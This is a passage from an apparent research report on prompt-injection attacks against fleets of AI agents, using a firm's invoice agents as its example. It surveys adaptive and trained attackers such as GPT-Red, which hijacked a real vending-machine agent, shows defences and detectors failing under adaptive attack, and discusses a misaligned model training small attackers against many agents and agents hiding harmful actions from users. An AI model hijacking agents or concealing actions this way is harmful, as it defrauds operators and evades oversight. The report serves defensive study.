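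*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* isolates the effect of the attacker's strength more cleanly, by running the same AgentDojo test with GPT-5 and with the smaller GPT-5-mini as the attacker. One target was Qwen3-4B, a small open model of the kind a firm might deploy cheaply in large numbers. When the attacker could tailor its text to one known task, switching from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5 raised the success rate only from 37% to 45%. When a single text had to work across many different tasks, the rate rose from 11% to 45%. With GPT-5 as the target, the same comparison showed a rise from 0.4% to 4.7%.

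Operators of a fleet should worry about this second kind of attack. Someone who emails 2,000 invoice agents cannot know what each one will be doing when the message arrives, and so needs text that works in most situations. Weak attackers can hijack an individual agent nearly as well as strong attackers can, but they seem to be much worse at writing one message that works on all of them. Even GPT-5's reusable texts never worked when the target was also GPT-5 and the attacker had not practised on that workplace.

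### Learning from failed attempts

Attackers that learn from their failures succeed more often than the formula for independent attempts predicts. In *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked one another, and themselves, in 21 jobs that resemble narrow deployments, such as drafting replies to support tickets, reviewing expenses and assessing vendors. Each of the 945 contests lasted up to 15 rounds. In the first round, the attackers succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, depending on the defender. Over 15 rounds, they succeeded against Opus in 7.9% of contests, against GPT-5.4 in 9.5% and against Gemini in 16.8%, and the rates were still rising when the contests stopped.

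A follow-up on three of the jobs shows that the gain came from remembering earlier attempts and the replies to them. Attackers with this memory won 13 of 36 contests, while attackers with the same number of attempts but no memory won none. This suggests that denying an attacker feedback helps an operator more than limiting how often it can try, though 36 contests is a small sample.

Memory also helps the defender. In another follow-up, the attackers' success rate fell from 57% to 31% when the defending model could see the earlier rounds. Agents in a fleet usually lack this advantage. If the attacker sends each variant of its email to a different invoice agent, it can learn from all the replies, while each agent sees only one odd message. A shared record of suspicious mail might restore some of this advantage, but the experiment did not test that.

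Jain and colleagues also replayed successful attacks unchanged. The attacks worked again on the same model in 67% of trials and on a different model in 12%. Attacks that had beaten GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but attacks that had beaten Gemini worked on GPT-5.4 in only 6 of 114. CAISI saw the same asymmetry in its public contest. Running half the invoice agents on a second model would therefore help most if that model were at least as robust as the first.

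Average rates obscured large differences between jobs. When the job required keeping a previous user's password secret, Opus failed in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3. When the job was to decide whether to accept a research paper, Opus never failed and Gemini failed 26 times. A firm whose model processes invoices would learn more from testing it on invoices than from any overall ranking. One weakness of the benchmark is that its frontier agents had no tools and the researchers checked only their written output. A successful attack therefore means that the model made a wrong decision or disclosed something, not that anyone moved money.

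*BrowseSafe++* (2026) gave the attacker a larger budget and found a similar pattern in agents that browse the web. On 1,024 tasks, fixed injections succeeded at most 4% of the time against each of seven models. When the attacker could make up to 64 attempts and adapt them to the target's behaviour, the success rate was 31% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, 65% for GPT-5.5, and between 79% and 95% for the other five. On more than a quarter of the tasks, the attacker succeeded against all seven models, though it had adapted to each one separately. Getting the agent to change something was harder than getting it to give a false answer. For Sonnet 5, the rates were 8% and 41% respectively. By that measure, an invoice agent is more likely to misreport a bill than to propose a payment the attacker asked for.

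### Models trained to attack

Training can add attacking skill beyond what comes with general capability. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, to specialize in finding prompt injections. OpenAI rewarded it for hijacking other models, and rewarded those models for resisting and for finishing their own tasks. The training used about as much compute as the same stage of training for one of OpenAI's production models.

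OpenAI compared GPT-Red with people on a replica of the public contest that CAISI had analysed. The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, and the target agents ran on GPT-5.1. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%, according to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026). The paper's tests of ordinary GPT-5.5 help to explain the difference. GPT-5.5 roughly matched the human testers when it had to write a single attack without trying it out, and did considerably better when it could test drafts on the target. GPT-Red, which could also test drafts and had special training, did best. Wallace and colleagues add that people may still think of kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

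A model's good record against human attackers is weak evidence about how it would fare against a frontier model, which should change how operators read the many older safety reports that rely on human testers. Kurakin and colleagues note that attacks written by people in that contest now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models, but their swarm succeeded against Argon in a third of scenarios. Some of the difference arises because the goals were harmless in one test and harmful in the other.

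GPT-Red also attacked a coding agent that ran on GPT-5.4 mini, a small model, in ten scenarios where the goal was to steal data. Both GPT-Red and ordinary GPT-5.5, which was tested for comparison, could apply lessons from one scenario to the next. GPT-5.5 kept up on the easier scenarios but stalled on the harder ones, while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks that worked. GPT-5.5 was much more capable than its target, so a large capability gap was not enough to succeed in every scenario.

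Weaker models can also successfully attack stronger ones. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an open model with only four billion parameters to attack agents that shop, manage code and handle everyday tasks. Within ten tries per case, it succeeded in 94% of cases against GPT-5.6-Luna and 45% against GPT-5.6-Terra, although OpenAI had used GPT-Red to make GPT-5.6 more resistant. Attackers trained with earlier methods succeeded in 0% of cases against both. The new attacker also succeeded in 47% of cases against GPT-6-Luna, which it had not been trained against.

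A formula based on general capability would have predicted almost no success here, so Panfilov and colleagues were right to warn about trained attackers. The result also means that an attacker does not need a frontier model for every message. A misaligned frontier model could in principle train or obtain a small specialist and run it against thousands of agents using little compute. Training the specialist would still require many queries to the targets, which the company hosting them might notice.

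Attackers trained against one model do not always succeed against others. *Heads of Security* (2026) reports on attackers trained against versions of gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model. One of them succeeded 90% of the time against GPT-4o-mini and 75% of the time against a larger version of the open model. None succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, and their success rate was at most 4% against several GPT-5 models. The attackers had no chance to adapt to these targets, so the low rates do not guarantee that the models would resist attackers that could.

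### The vending machine

The experiment closest to this report's subject targeted an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. Andon Labs had supplied the machine, and the agent talked to customers on Slack, tracked stock, set prices and ordered goods. The researchers gave GPT-Red a description of the system and three goals: to cut the price of an expensive item to the minimum of $0.50, to have the agent order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order. GPT-Red practised on a close simulation of the system, then attacked the real agent and achieved all three goals. OpenAI disclosed the vulnerabilities, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results in July 2026.

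This is a full hijacking with real effects, and setting a price is as routine for this agent as proposing a payment is for an invoice agent. GPT-Red also made its failed attempts in private, so the operator had little chance to notice them.

The GPT-Red experiment differs from the feared scenario in several ways, most of which made the attack easier. People chose the target and the goals, and GPT-Red did what they asked, so the result is not evidence that a misaligned model would attack anything. OpenAI had trained GPT-Red for this work, at great expense, and keeps it separate from the models it sells. The simulation probably helped GPT-Red most. An outsider attacking the accounting firm could download the small model but would have to guess the firm's instructions and the exact form of its tools. It is unknown how much a poor simulation would have hurt GPT-Red's performance.

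The experiment also left out most of what a takeover of many systems would involve. GPT-Red attacked one agent, and each goal required only a brief lapse by that agent. GPT-Red did not have to stay hidden, keep control after a customer complained, or combine the agent's permissions with those of other systems. Its three successes against one vending machine show that such an attack can succeed against a working product, but they do not establish a success rate, and the experiment was not designed to test whether a less capable attacker would also have succeeded.

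### What capability buys each side

Capability seems to help an attacker most when the attacker can watch what the target does and try again, and when one text has to work on many targets. It helps much less in a single tailored attack on a weak model, because a mediocre attacker can often succeed at that too. Part of Argon's advantage in the swarm study was that it spotted promising approaches sooner and concentrated its effort on them. Kurakin and colleagues suspect that this skill goes together with general hacking ability. Argon had by far the highest score of five attackers on a test of exploiting software flaws, but GLM-5.3 scored much higher than Kimi K3 on that test and was no better at prompt injection. Five models are too few to establish whether the two abilities are linked.

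General capability also does not reliably predict how well a model attacks. In the contests run by Jain and colleagues, Opus 4.6 won 17% of its attacks and GPT-5.4 only 5%, although the two defended about equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, won 12%. The researchers point out that an attacker's own refusals limit what it finds, and *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* also reports safety-trained attackers declining to take part. These refusals are a real protection for now, but a misaligned model would presumably not refuse, so experiments with safety-trained attackers may understate the danger. Model size is not a reliable predictor either. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026), which tested whether attackers could make older Llama models give unfaithful answers, found that the small Phi-3.5-mini did better than attackers with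 70 billion parameters or more.

Capability alone does little to protect a model from hijacking. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), an analysis of the public contest, concluded that robustness depended more on a model's family and how its developer had trained it than on its capability. Within a family, more capable models may be more robust. Attacks succeeded 0.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5, 1.0% on Sonnet 4.5 and 1.3% on Haiku 4.5. But *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), which studied models that sort search results, found that larger models were often easier to manipulate with fixed injections, though there were exceptions. A model that follows instructions better may also be more likely to follow injected ones.

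Tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, cheap model of the sort that might read invoices, show how little a single robustness figure means. Human testers hijacked it in 1.3% of attempts, attackers trained on another model never did, and the adaptive attacker in *BrowseSafe++* succeeded on 79% of tasks. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the tests used different tasks and counted success differently, but a firm that had seen only the first two would have thought its agents nearly safe.

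A firm can protect its system better without buying a better model, because the software around a weak model can matter as much as the choice of model. In an open competition that Jain and colleagues organised, every team had to use the same small model, gpt-oss-20b, and wrote its own software to run it. Attack success rates differed by 26.5 percentage points between the best and worst defending programs. This gap was larger than the one between the three frontier defenders in the main experiment, although the attackers and the scoring rounds were different.

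## Tests of defences trained into the model or placed in front of it

An accounting firm that wants to protect its invoice agents from planted emails can choose a model trained to resist them, or it can put a second model in front of the agent to screen the mail. Both are model-level defences, which work only if a model judges text correctly. Until 2025, many of these defences had near-perfect published results. Researchers then tested them with attacks designed to beat them, and almost all the defences failed. Developers have since changed how they train models, and the newest models resist far more attacks, although some of the tests behind that claim again leave out attacks designed to beat the defence.

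### How the defences work

The easiest defence to add is extra wording in the model's input. Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, so that the model still follows it. Spotlighting uses special markers to show the model which text to trust.

Other defences change the model itself. OpenAI trains its models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the operator's instructions above the user's, and the user's above anything a tool returns. Wallace and colleagues describe training tasks in which a high-ranked message sets a rule, such as never revealing a PIN, and a lower-ranked message tries to get the model to break it. Ordinary code checks the output, and the model earns a reward if it kept the rule. In an invoice agent, the firm's page of instructions would rank high, and an email would rank low because it arrives through the mailbox tool.

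A ranking settles conflicts between instructions, so it helps most when planted text contradicts the operator. But the firm instructs the agent to propose payments, so an email that asks for one more payment may not contradict the operator. A stricter approach is to train the model to ignore all instructions in certain parts of its input. StruQ, short for structured queries, puts the task in one field and the material in another, and trains the model on examples where the correct answer ignores an instruction in the material. Meta SecAlign applies a similar idea to agents that use tools. This suits an invoice agent, which rarely needs to obey an email. It doesn't help when the planted text is false information, such as a wrong bank account number, because the agent is supposed to use the data it receives.

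Adversarial training puts attacks into a model's training and rewards the model for resisting them. How well it works has depended heavily on whether developers take the attacks from a fixed collection or run an attacker alongside the training that looks for new attacks as the model learns to resist the old ones.

Detectors are filters, usually small models, that screen the agent's input or output without changing the agent's own model. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested four of them in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). Three were versions of BERT, an early and very small language model, which the detectors' developers had trained on a mixture of innocent text and known attacks. Detectors of this kind are easy to add and take little compute to run, so they are the sort of filter that Ball and colleagues' theorem is about.

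Two less common detectors rely on something the attacker isn't supposed to know. Data Sentinel gives a model the suspicious text along with a secret key to repeat, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails to repeat the key. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the material the agent read, not the user's request.

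### The adaptive tests of 2025

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences with attacks adapted to each one. The attacks got past all eight, with success rates consistently above 50%.

Later that year Nasr and colleagues, a team from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other institutions, did the same with twelve defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks. For each defence they chose the automated method they thought most likely to work, and used it to try out attack texts and revise them based on the results. They also ran an online contest in which more than 500 people attacked some of the defences.

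| Defence | Approach | Success of the best automated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Extra wording | Above 95% for each |
| RPO | Extra wording, against jailbreaks | 98% |
| StruQ | Training | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training | 96% |
| Circuit Breakers | Training, against jailbreaks | 100% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | Above 90% for each |
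| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Second run | 95% |

The models and tasks differ from row to row, so the table can't be used to rank the defences. It does show how much higher the success rates are than in earlier tests with AgentDojo's fixed attacks, where they were as low as 1% against the two wording defences and 2% against Meta SecAlign.

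The training defences mostly failed because the model treated planted text as text from a higher-ranked source. Ranking sources is a learned behaviour, and it depends on labels that are also text the model has to interpret.

The detectors failed for a different reason. Many of the successful attack texts read like harmless, routine office procedure, so a detector could have blocked them only by also blocking a good deal of innocent text, and the detectors already raised more false alarms than the other defences. Combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors worth having against unsophisticated attacks, which is probably right for a firm that receives mostly mass-produced fraud.

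The automated attack against MELON succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time when given the published design. This should particularly worry fleet operators, because an attacker who learns a defence's design once can use that knowledge against all 2,000 agents.

These tests favoured the attacker. Nasr and colleagues set no tight limit on the attacker's computing power, and after each attempt on a detector they gave the attacker the detector's confidence score, which someone emailing an invoice agent wouldn't see. They defend this choice by citing the usual security rule of assuming that the attacker knows the system. They also argue that a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day isn't secure in the way that encryption is. The assumption is close to realistic for a frontier model attacking a fleet of cheap agents, because the frontier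 model could practise on private copies of the agents' model and of many detectors.

In 2025, human attackers outperformed automated search. On a subset of scenarios, the contestants as a group succeeded in every one, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, has since outperformed human attackers.

### Why fixed tests had misled

A fixed test takes a list A of known attacks and reports the average success rate,

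(1/|A|) × Σ p(a), summed over the attacks a in A,

where p(a) is the chance that attack a gets past the defence. An adaptive attacker needs one good attack, so it cares about

max p(a), taken over every attack it can find with its budget.

The average attack success rate can be close to zero while the maximum is close to one. This is especially likely when the defence's designers had access to the list of attacks, or a similar one. The attacks in public collections worked on some earlier model, and designers often train or tune on similar examples. Nasr and colleagues say that defences with near-zero rates on public benchmarks are often among the easiest to break with new attacks.

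Some designers had gone further and run automated attacks, but they usually chose general-purpose ones, ran them with little computation and didn't adapt them to the defence. One popular method takes 500 rounds of 512 queries to optimise a string of only 20 tokens, or word fragments. If a designer ran a method like that only briefly and it failed, they could easily conclude that the defence was strong when the attack had been too weak to test it.

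Researchers had made the same mistake with image classifiers a decade earlier. Training a classifier on a fixed set of doctored images didn't protect it from new ones. Training helped when the developer searched for the most damaging alteration at every step, but only against the kinds of alteration included in the search. Nasr and colleagues concluded from this that developers of language models should search for attacks as part of training.

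### GPT-5.6 and training against GPT-Red

OpenAI has now trained models against attacks on a large scale, and it built GPT-Red mainly to produce attacks for this training. In a controlled experiment, Wallace, Milad Nasr and colleagues trained a smaller GPT-5-series model against three attackers: a fixed model, a fixed model that could test its draft attacks on the defender, and a model that trained at the same time as the defender. The third attacker produced the most robust defender, and did so fastest. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks in training GPT-5.6.

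The published results for GPT-5.6 range from about 50% to 100% resistance, and they measure different things.

The lowest figures come from material that OpenAI kept out of the training. It sorted a set of GPT-Red's attacks by strength, trained on the weaker half and tested on the stronger half. It also held back one dataset from each area, such as web search, and everything to do with coding agents. On these sets, average resistance rose during training to between just over 50% and 89%. Some of the tests contain errors that keep any model from reaching 100%. The held-out results are the most informative ones for the accounting firm, because no developer has trained a model on the firm's own tools and instructions either.

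In another test, GPT-Red made new attacks on each recent OpenAI model in scenarios from the public contest of 2025. Fewer than 4% of its attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeded. The rate may be lower in OpenAI's products, because OpenAI ran the test without their other safeguards. But it is probably more important that GPT-5.6 had trained against GPT-Red, so other attackers may succeed more often. The small attacker that Yin and colleagues trained separately often succeeded against two versions of GPT-5.6.

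When OpenAI replayed the attacks that people had written for the contest, none succeeded against GPT-5.6. The grading software recorded one success, but a person checked it and found that it was an error. Because the set of attacks was fixed, the test doesn't measure how well the model resists new attacks designed against it. It does show that attackers can't simply reuse what worked in 2025, as most low-effort attackers would try to do.

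OpenAI also tested direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the operator. Against one hard class of these, resistance rose from 5.2% for GPT-5.1, which was trained on the instruction hierarchy without GPT-Red, to 95.9% for GPT-5.6. A customer service agent would benefit more from this than an invoice agent, because it talks to strangers.

### The public competition of 2025

The replayed attacks came from the contest that CAISI analysed, which the company Gray Swan ran with several developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the final results,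 and against Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1 in every scenario they faced.

In most scenarios, these rates count an attack as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and also gave the user a final reply with no sign of it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, roughly twice its headline rate, and hid it in about half of those cases. Nobody at the accounting firm closely reads the replies of 2,000 agents, so the rate of harmful actions, hidden or not, is more relevant for a fleet.

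In other ways the contest was easier than a real attack, because contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action to trigger. The organisers regard the contest's success rates as an upper limit for attacks that get a single turn.

For every model, the number of successful attacks grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, and the contestants showed no sign of running out of ideas. One group of 63 nearly identical texts worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. This is a risk for fleets, because someone who finds such a text needs to know very little about any particular agent.

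The organisers later reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models and two others. Of these, 2.5% succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 53% against Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model. The attacks that had succeeded against Opus worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had succeeded against Qwen worked on Opus. The open-weight models were generally less robust. They included Meta's SecAlign 70B, the model trained to keep instructions and data apart.

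By autumn 2026, GPT-5.6 and recent Gemini models resisted nearly all of this test's attacks, so it was of little further use for measuring frontier models. The organisers had expected something like this and promised new contests every quarter, with new scenarios and current models.

### Developers' figures in 2026

Gray Swan built a newer benchmark from its 2026 contests. Its score is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over the scenarios. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results on 1,810 of the benchmark's attacks, and The Decoder reports Anthropic's results for its own models.

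| Model | At least one success in 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 2.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |

The two companies may have used different selections of attacks, so the trend within each company is more reliable than the comparison between them. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards, which suggests that a gap of a few tenths of a point means very little.

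GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every genuine attack from the 2025 contest, but attacks from 2026, which drew on only a few more months of new ideas from human contestants, succeeded within 15 attempts in 27% of cases. The newer benchmark is also a list of finished attacks, and people presumably wrote most of them against other models. It therefore has the weakness of every fixed test, and renewing it regularly only partly makes up for that.

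On OpenAI's own test with attacks from GPT-Red, average resistance per attempt rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra. OpenAI has stopped reporting two older injection tests because recent models had saturated them.

The 2025 attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro. The later Gemini 4 Argon was the most robust model in Google DeepMind's swarm study, though not immune.

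Anthropic's browser tests are the best recent evidence for adding safeguards around the model. According to VentureBeat, attacks on a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5% of the time without safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them. This seems to conflict with what Nasr and colleagues found about detectors, probably because the attackers were different. In a post on browser defences from the time of Opus 4.5, Anthropic says its internal tester tries and combines techniques already known to work, with 100 attempts per environment. Such a tester adapts, but much less than one that optimises its text against the detector's own score. If Anthropic used a similar tester for Opus 4.8, 0.5% is a fair estimate of the success rate for ordinary criminals, but it is optimistic for attacks by a frontier model.

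In browser tests, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in none of 129 scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the true success rate could be as high as about 2.3%, at 95% confidence. Repeated attempts can also raise the success rate. VentureBeat reported that when Opus 4.6 worked through a graphical interface, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% had succeeded by the 200th.

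### Whether the gains reach a fleet

Almost all the good results come from the newest models of two or three companies, but the accounting firm's agents run on a small model, which may be old and may have open weights.

Small size alone need not prevent a model from resisting attacks. The controlled experiment with GPT-Red used a smaller model as the defender, and the versions of GPT-5.6 share most of the benefit. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks in OpenAI's tests succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, 3.32% against Terra and 2.94% against Luna. Luna is the most robust of the three by this measure, but Yin and colleagues' attacker beat it about twice as often as it beat Terra, so a firm relying on the published rates to choose between them could easily pick the wrong model.

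A model's age is a bigger problem, because developers deliver robustness with new releases and a firm that stays on an old model doesn't get it. When OpenAI replayed a set of GPT-Red's attacks, they succeeded up to nearly twice as often on its earlier GPT-5 models. Without safeguards, 50.7% of browser attacks succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, compared with 31.5% against Opus 4.8. Upgrading takes work, since the firm has to check that the new model still reads invoices correctly. A shared model helps here because the firm can check it once and then move all 2,000 agents together.

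With open-weight models, the operator gets only the resistance that the publisher trained in. In the swarm study, three capable models had close to none. The firm could train its own copy further, but Nasr and colleagues broke the published recipes that it could afford, and training on GPT-Red's scale is far beyond its means. A narrow agent might need less training, since it only has to resist attacks on one kind of task. Yin and colleagues have also shown that a very small model can learn to attack well. Whether training against such an attacker would protect an invoice agent cheaply is an open question worth testing.

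A firm might also turn off the model's step-by-step reasoning to save money. The evidence on whether this makes it easier to hijack is mixed. In the rerun of the contest's attacks, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* found that 30% succeeded against Kimi K2 with reasoning and 35% without. But against Opus 4.8 with its safeguards, 0.5% succeeded with reasoning and none without.

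Some services pass certain requests to a weaker model when a safeguard is triggered, so the model that handles an operator's text may not be the one named in the contract. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, says that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5.1, every successful attack ran on the weaker fallback model. If so, an operator needs the robustness figure for the weakest model that might handle its text.

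Even very low hijack rates leave a fleet with some expected losses. An attacker who sent one message of GPT-Red's quality to each of 2,000 agents would hijack about four of them on average at Astra's rate of 0.21% per attempt, and about 59 at Luna's rate of 2.94%. These figures are rough because the rates come from other tasks and the agents would tend to fail together.

False alarms grow with the fleet as well. Suppose a share π of all emails are attacks, and a detector catches a share t of the attacks and wrongly flags a share f of the innocent emails. The share of alarms that are real is then

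πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

The invoice fleet receives 100,000 emails a day. If 20 of them are attacks, and the detector catches 90% of attacks and flags 1% of innocent mail, it raises about 1,018 alarms a day, of which 18 are real. Someone has to check the 1,000 false alarms, or the firm has to leave those invoices waiting. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce the total to about 118 alarms a day. If an attacker adapts to the detector, the share of attacks it catches could fall below 10%, as it did for three of the four detectors in 2025. The firm would then catch perhaps one or two attacks a day, with the same number of false alarms.

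Wherever the firm sets the threshold, it has to trade missed attacks against false alarms. Anthropic describes the same choice for the classifiers that guard Claude Fable 5 against misuse. It widened their safety margin to stop harmful requests more reliably, and accepted that they would block more innocent ones. When a general assistant blocks an innocent request, the mistake affects one user. In a fleet with a single detector, a large supplier that redesigns its invoices could set off the same false alarm at hundreds of clients on the same morning, and the quickest fix would be to switch the detector off.

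## Tests of security rules enforced outside the model

Enforcement outside the model means that ordinary software applies fixed rules about which actions an agent may take, whatever the model outputs. Because the software checks only what the agent is about to do, it doesn't have to judge whether an email is an attack. A detector does have to make that judgement, and a skilled writer can mislead it. Systems that enforce rules outside the model have stopped nearly all the attacks in most published tests, including the few in which the attacker adapted to the defence. They also make agents less useful and do little against fraud that stays within the rules.

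### Three older ideas

Computer security had to deal with untrustworthy programs long before language models, and the new systems reuse three of its ideas. One is least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task needs. For example, an invoice agent could read one client's mail and propose payments, but it could not delete mail or edit the supplier register. Least privilege is one of eight design principles that the computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder listed in 1975, and *LLM Agents Should Employ Security Principles* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents should follow the list.

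Another idea is a checkpoint for actions, which security engineers call a reference monitor. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces it to a 1972 report for the US Air Force, which set three requirements: every action must pass through the checkpoint, attackers must be unable to tamper with it, and it must be small enough for people to verify. In an agent, the natural place for it is between the model and the tools, because the agent can change the outside world only through its tools.

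The third idea comes from Kenneth Biba's 1977 model of data integrity, in which a program that reads untrustworthy data becomes as untrustworthy as the data, and an untrustworthy program may not change anything important. An invoice agent that had read a stranger's email would be trusted no more than the stranger, and could not propose a payment. Applied literally, this would make the agent useless, since its job is to read strangers' emails and propose payments. CaMeL, FIDES and Progent are three attempts to keep most of the protection while letting the agent work.

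### A plan fixed in advance

Debenedetti, who had also led the work on AgentDojo, published CaMeL with other colleagues in 2025. It develops an earlier proposal by Willison to split an agent between two models, one that plans and never sees untrusted text, and one that reads untrusted text and has no tools. *CaMeLoT* (2026) and Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, both describe how it works. If the accounting firm asked it to propose a payment for each new invoice, it would take these steps:

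1. The planning model receives the firm's request and a description of the tools, but no emails. It writes a short program: fetch the new mail, extract the supplier's name, the invoice number and the amount, look up the supplier's bank account in the register, and propose the payment.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools.
3. When the program needs a fact from an email, the interpreter gives the email to the second model. That model can only return a value, such as a name or an amount, which the interpreter stores.
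4. The interpreter attaches a record to every value, showing where it came from and who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their records.
5. Before each tool call, a short piece of code examines the tool, the values going into it and their records, and allows or denies the call.

CaMeL writes the program before it reads any email, so a planted email cannot add a step. The email can still supply a false value to an existing step, so CaMeL also needs the records and the final check.

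### Labels and permission lists

A fixed plan is a handicap when the right next step depends on what the agent finds. FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, lets the agent plan one step at a time. It labels each piece of data with the people who could have written it and the people who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces of data x and y, the labels combine as

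writers(xy) = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

readers(xy) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y).

A summary based on a stranger's email and a confidential contract therefore counts as partly the stranger's work, and only people allowed to read both documents may read it. The system can also use a simpler pair of labels, trusted and untrusted.

When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text and shows the planning model only a name for it, so the planner stays trusted. If the planner needs to know whether an email contains an invoice, it can have an isolated model answer yes or no. A planted email can make that answer wrong, but a yes or no is too short to carry instructions. The software checks the data's labels before any important action. For example, it can require a message's recipient to come from a trusted source while letting the message's text depend on untrusted material.

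Progent, described by Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, does not track data at all. It compares each tool call with a list of rules about tools and their inputs, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Letting a model rewrite the rules would be dangerous if planted text could influence it, so a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, compares the old and new rules. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that the rules P allow, a change to new rules P′ takes effect automatically only when

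A(P′) ⊆ A(P),

that is, when the new rules allow nothing that the old ones did not. Any other change needs approval, either from a person or from a setting the operator chose earlier. An operator can also add Progent to an existing agent by routing its tool calls through a separate program, whereas CaMeL and FIDES require rebuilding the agent.

### Results on AgentDojo

The table gives the published AgentDojo results. The CaMeL figures are as Narisetty and colleagues report them.

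| System | Successful attacks | Tasks completed | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | None of the kind it is designed to stop | 77%, against 84% without it | 2.8 times as much text read by models and 2.7 times as much written |
| FIDES | 0, against 152 without it | 41% to 59% depending on the workplace, against 70% to 99% without it | Extra model calls, not measured |
| Progent | 1.0%, against 39.9% without it | About the same as without it | About 15 times as many model calls in the trial by Narisetty and colleagues |

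The rows are not a ranking, because the CaMeL result used OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, and the other two used the older GPT-4o.

In their summary, Costa and colleagues say that FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent, by which they mean one subject to the same checks. Their table shows that in the simulated bank, a basic agent without checks completed 99% of the tasks, while FIDES with checks completed 53%. Many of those failures were by design, because the user had asked the agent to read a file and do what it said, which the rules forbid. Replacing GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model, as the planner raised completion in the travel agency from 41% to 68%.

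The experiment also tested the two parts of the design separately. FIDES let 21 attacks through when the checks were switched off. Even the basic agent let none through with the checks on, but it completed only 20% of the Slack tasks, compared with 48% for FIDES. So the checks provided the security, and hiding untrusted text preserved some of the usefulness.

In that experiment, Costa and colleagues labelled a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This makes the security result look better than it should, because an accounting firm would not know in advance which data attacks will use. It would have to decide for itself which fields in an invoice, a calendar or a supplier record a stranger can influence.

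Progent's 1.0% attack success rate is for a careless user who approves every loosening of the rules. When a person reviewed the first set of rules and each later loosening, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed changes needed approval. Progent also improved agents whose models already resisted attacks well, cutting the success rate against Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%, so outside rules can add protection even when a firm uses a robust model.

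### Two fraudulent emails

The invoice agents show what these rules can and cannot stop. Suppose an email arrives that seems to come from a client's paper supplier. It includes a convincing invoice, says the supplier has changed banks, and asks for payment to a new account.

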